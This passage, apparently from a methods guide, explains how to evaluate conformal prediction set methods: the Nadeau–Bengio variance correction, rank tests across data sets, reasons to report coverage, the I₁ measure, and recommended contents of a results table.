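The covariance measures how far the two results rise and fall together. Readers can't calculate it from the two separate standard deviations, so authors have to report the standard deviation of the differences.

### Runs that share examples

Dividing by √5 assumes independent runs, but random divisions of one pool reuse the same examples. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied this problem for experiments that repeatedly split a data set into training and test parts. Their correction can be derived in three steps:

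1. Suppose the results of R runs each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/R). More runs shrink the second term but not the first.
2. The variance S² that a researcher calculates from the R results is too small. On average it equals σ² × (1 − ρ), because shared variation does not show up as differences between runs.
3. Nobody knows ρ, so use the share of the data in the test part as an approximation. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is the number of test examples divided by the number of training examples.

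Substituting these gives

corrected variance of the average = S² × (1/R + test examples/training examples).

The usual formula has only the 1/R term. The *PairedStatsCorrected* class in Weka, a machine-learning software package, applies the correction and takes the ratio of test to training examples as an input.

When the classifier stays fixed and only the calibration set changes, the correction can use the number of calibration examples in place of the number of training examples. If the calibration and test sets are the same size, the ratio of test to calibration examples is 1. For Methods C and D, the corrected standard error is then 0.022 × √(1/5 + 1) ≈ 0.024, and the difference of 0.11 labels is still about 4.5 times as large. The corrected 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.18 labels, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 without the correction.

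In the earlier example of 2,000 inputs with a fixed threshold, the usual formula gave only a tenth of the true uncertainty of 0.045 labels. The corrected formula gives 0.045 × √(0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.045, very close to the true value. The second term in the correction is exact for any split when the threshold is fixed. With calibration or retraining, ρ is harder to know, so the corrected figure is only an approximation.

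Nadeau and Bengio point out that most significance tests then in use ignored the variation due to the choice of training set. Their correction cannot account for that variation when a study reuses one trained network.

The correction changes how one should read the SOCOP results on exam questions. SOCOP's sets averaged 2.477 labels and the smallest-set method's 2.426, with standard deviations of 0.034 and 0.030. Treating the methods' results as unrelated and ignoring the overlap between runs, the difference is about 11 standard errors. But each run tested on 5,000 questions from a pool of 14,000, so the ratio of test questions to the rest is 5/9. The correction then reduces the difference to about 1.5 standard errors. The true figure is probably higher, since both methods used the same classifier and questions and their results should rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the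 differences would settle the matter, but the tables don't include it. (The gain in singletons, 8.8 percentage points, is clear under any of these calculations.)

### Comparing methods across several data sets

No number of runs on one data set can show whether a method would also do better on another. A comparison that addresses that question has to treat each data set as one observation. Averaging set sizes across data sets works badly, because a difference of four labels on a problem with 1,000 classes can outweigh a proportionally much larger difference on a problem with ten.

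In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended tests based on ranks instead. For two methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and checks whether one method's wins hold most of the high ranks. Suppose Method D has smaller sets on five of six data sets, by 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 4 labels, and larger sets on the sixth, by 0.01. The loss is the smallest difference and gets rank 1. The wins get ranks 2 to 6, so the difference of 4 labels counts only as the largest of the six. If neither method were better, all 64 patterns of wins and losses would be equally likely. Only four of them favour either method at least this strongly, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 6%.

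Demšar recommended the Friedman test for comparing more than two methods. It ranks the methods on each data set and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than expected by chance.

These tests need at least six data sets to reach a p-value below 5%. With three, a method that wins on every one has a p-value of 2/8, or 25%. Boman used three data sets and four networks, which give twelve combinations, but each data set's photographs appear in four of them, so they should not count as twelve independent observations. Entering 100 divisions of one pool into a rank test would be a similar mistake.

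### Whether to report coverage

Boman argues against reporting coverage because only chance or a faulty implementation can make it miss its target. That is a good reason not to rank methods by coverage, but a weaker reason to leave it out, because readers want to know whether an implementation was faulty.

Boman's own paper describes a third cause, tied scores. If u is zero in the APS or RAPS formula, the top label of every input has a score of zero. Suppose a classifier is right 97% of the time and α is 0.1. More than 90% of the calibration scores are then zero, so the threshold is zero and every set contains only the top label. Coverage is 97%, although the code is correct and the result is not due to chance. Breaking the ties would lower coverage to 90% by emptying about 7% of the sets. Average set size would fall from 1.0 to about 0.93, which would look like an improvement if coverage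 were not reported.

Readers also need the published coverage to judge whether a comparison of set sizes is fair. The SOCOP study by Wang and colleagues includes Plug-In, a simple method without calibration that adds labels until their estimated probabilities total at least 95%. With ResNet152-v2, its sets averaged 45.0 labels, compared with 2.27 for the smallest-set method. Its coverage was 96.8%, above 95.0%, so some of the extra labels went toward extra coverage.

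Correct coverage does not prove that the code is right. A bug in the first version of Boman's paper made one score, Fast Gradient, look much worse than it was. Fast Gradient estimates how far a network's internal features would have to move to produce the candidate label. After the correction, it gave the best result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Boman does not explain the bug, but if it affected the score in the same way during calibration and testing, coverage would have stayed on target, as it does even when the score is random noise. Checking coverage can reveal a wrong threshold or a calibration set that overlaps with the training data, but not a badly calculated score.

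### One number for many error rates

Average set size depends on α, and two methods can change places as α changes. Boman therefore averages set size over a range of error rates, from zero up to the classifier's own. If A is the classifier's accuracy, the measure is

I₁ = (1/(1 − A)) × ∫ (average set size at α) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1 − A.

For a classifier with 93% accuracy, the range ends at α = 0.07. Boman calculated the average set size at 50 error rates, starting at 0.001, and joined the points with straight lines to find the area. The label scores don't depend on α, so using 50 error rates takes little extra computation. Boman reported medians and quartiles over the 100 divisions, which describe skewed results better than a mean and standard deviation.

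The first version of Boman's measure, which combines α and set size in one number and runs over every α from 0 to 1, is essentially the S criterion of Vovk and colleagues, the average sum of the p-values. Boman knew of no earlier measure that combined the two. Stopping at the classifier's error rate instead of 1 is a useful change because it excludes most empty sets.

The strictest error rates can account for most of I₁. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and its sets average 40 labels at α = 0.001, 6 at 0.02, 2.5 at 0.05 and 1.1 at 0.1. Joining these points gives an I₁ of about 6.5, and two thirds of it comes from error rates below 2%. Someone who works at α = 0.05 would see sets averaging 2.5 labels.

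The starting point of the error-rate range matters for the same reason. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, sets can hold up to 1,000 labels, so leaving out error rates below 0.001 could lower I₁ by as much as 4.2 labels. The published I₁ values for the best scores are around 8.

I₁ is also unsuitable for comparing networks. On CIFAR-100, the distance to the label had an I₁ of 5.57 with ResNet-50 and 5.07 with the less accurate ResNet-18. But the average for ResNet-50 stops at an error rate of 15%, while the one for ResNet-18 extends to 18.5% and so includes more of the small sets. If ResNet-18's sets hold about one label in that extra range, its average up to 15% is about 5.9, which is larger than ResNet-50's. Boman uses I₁ mainly to compare scores on the same network, which avoids this problem.

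The main results show only the best version of each score, chosen on the same test data used to report those results. The distance to the class average had six versions for ResNet-50, and their results on ImageNet ranged from 8.5 to 118.7. The best version also changed between networks. On CIFAR-100, comparing internal features worked best for ResNet-50, but for ResNet-18 it did worse than comparing probabilities (3.48 against 3.12). Boman published the results for every version in an appendix.

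### What a results table should state

To interpret any figure in a results table, a reader needs to know the sizes of the calibration and test sets, the number of runs, what changed between runs (such as the data split or the trained classifier), whether all methods used the same splits, and which data the researchers used for tuning. The caption should also identify each ± as a standard deviation or a standard error and, for a standard error, specify whether it accounts for examples shared between runs.

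The criteria themselves need different figures:

| Criterion | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Target, mean, and standard deviation across runs beside the predicted one | A mismatch can reveal ties or a fault in the calibration, and a method that covers less can look more efficient |
| Average set size | Mean and standard deviation at each α, with the share of empty sets | The mean shows typical efficiency, the standard deviation shows what one calibration may give, and empty sets lower the average without helping the user |
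| Singleton rate | Mean and standard deviation at each α, with the error rate among singletons | Average set size does not determine the singleton rate, and users may act on wrong singletons |
| Difference between two methods, for set size and for singleton rate | Mean, standard deviation across shared runs, and corrected standard error | The separate standard deviations do not show how steady the difference is |

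If the results across runs are skewed or fall into groups, a plot or the quartiles should accompany the mean. The table can include I₁ as a summary over many error rates, but it should still give the set sizes at particular values of α, because anyone building a predictor has to choose one value.
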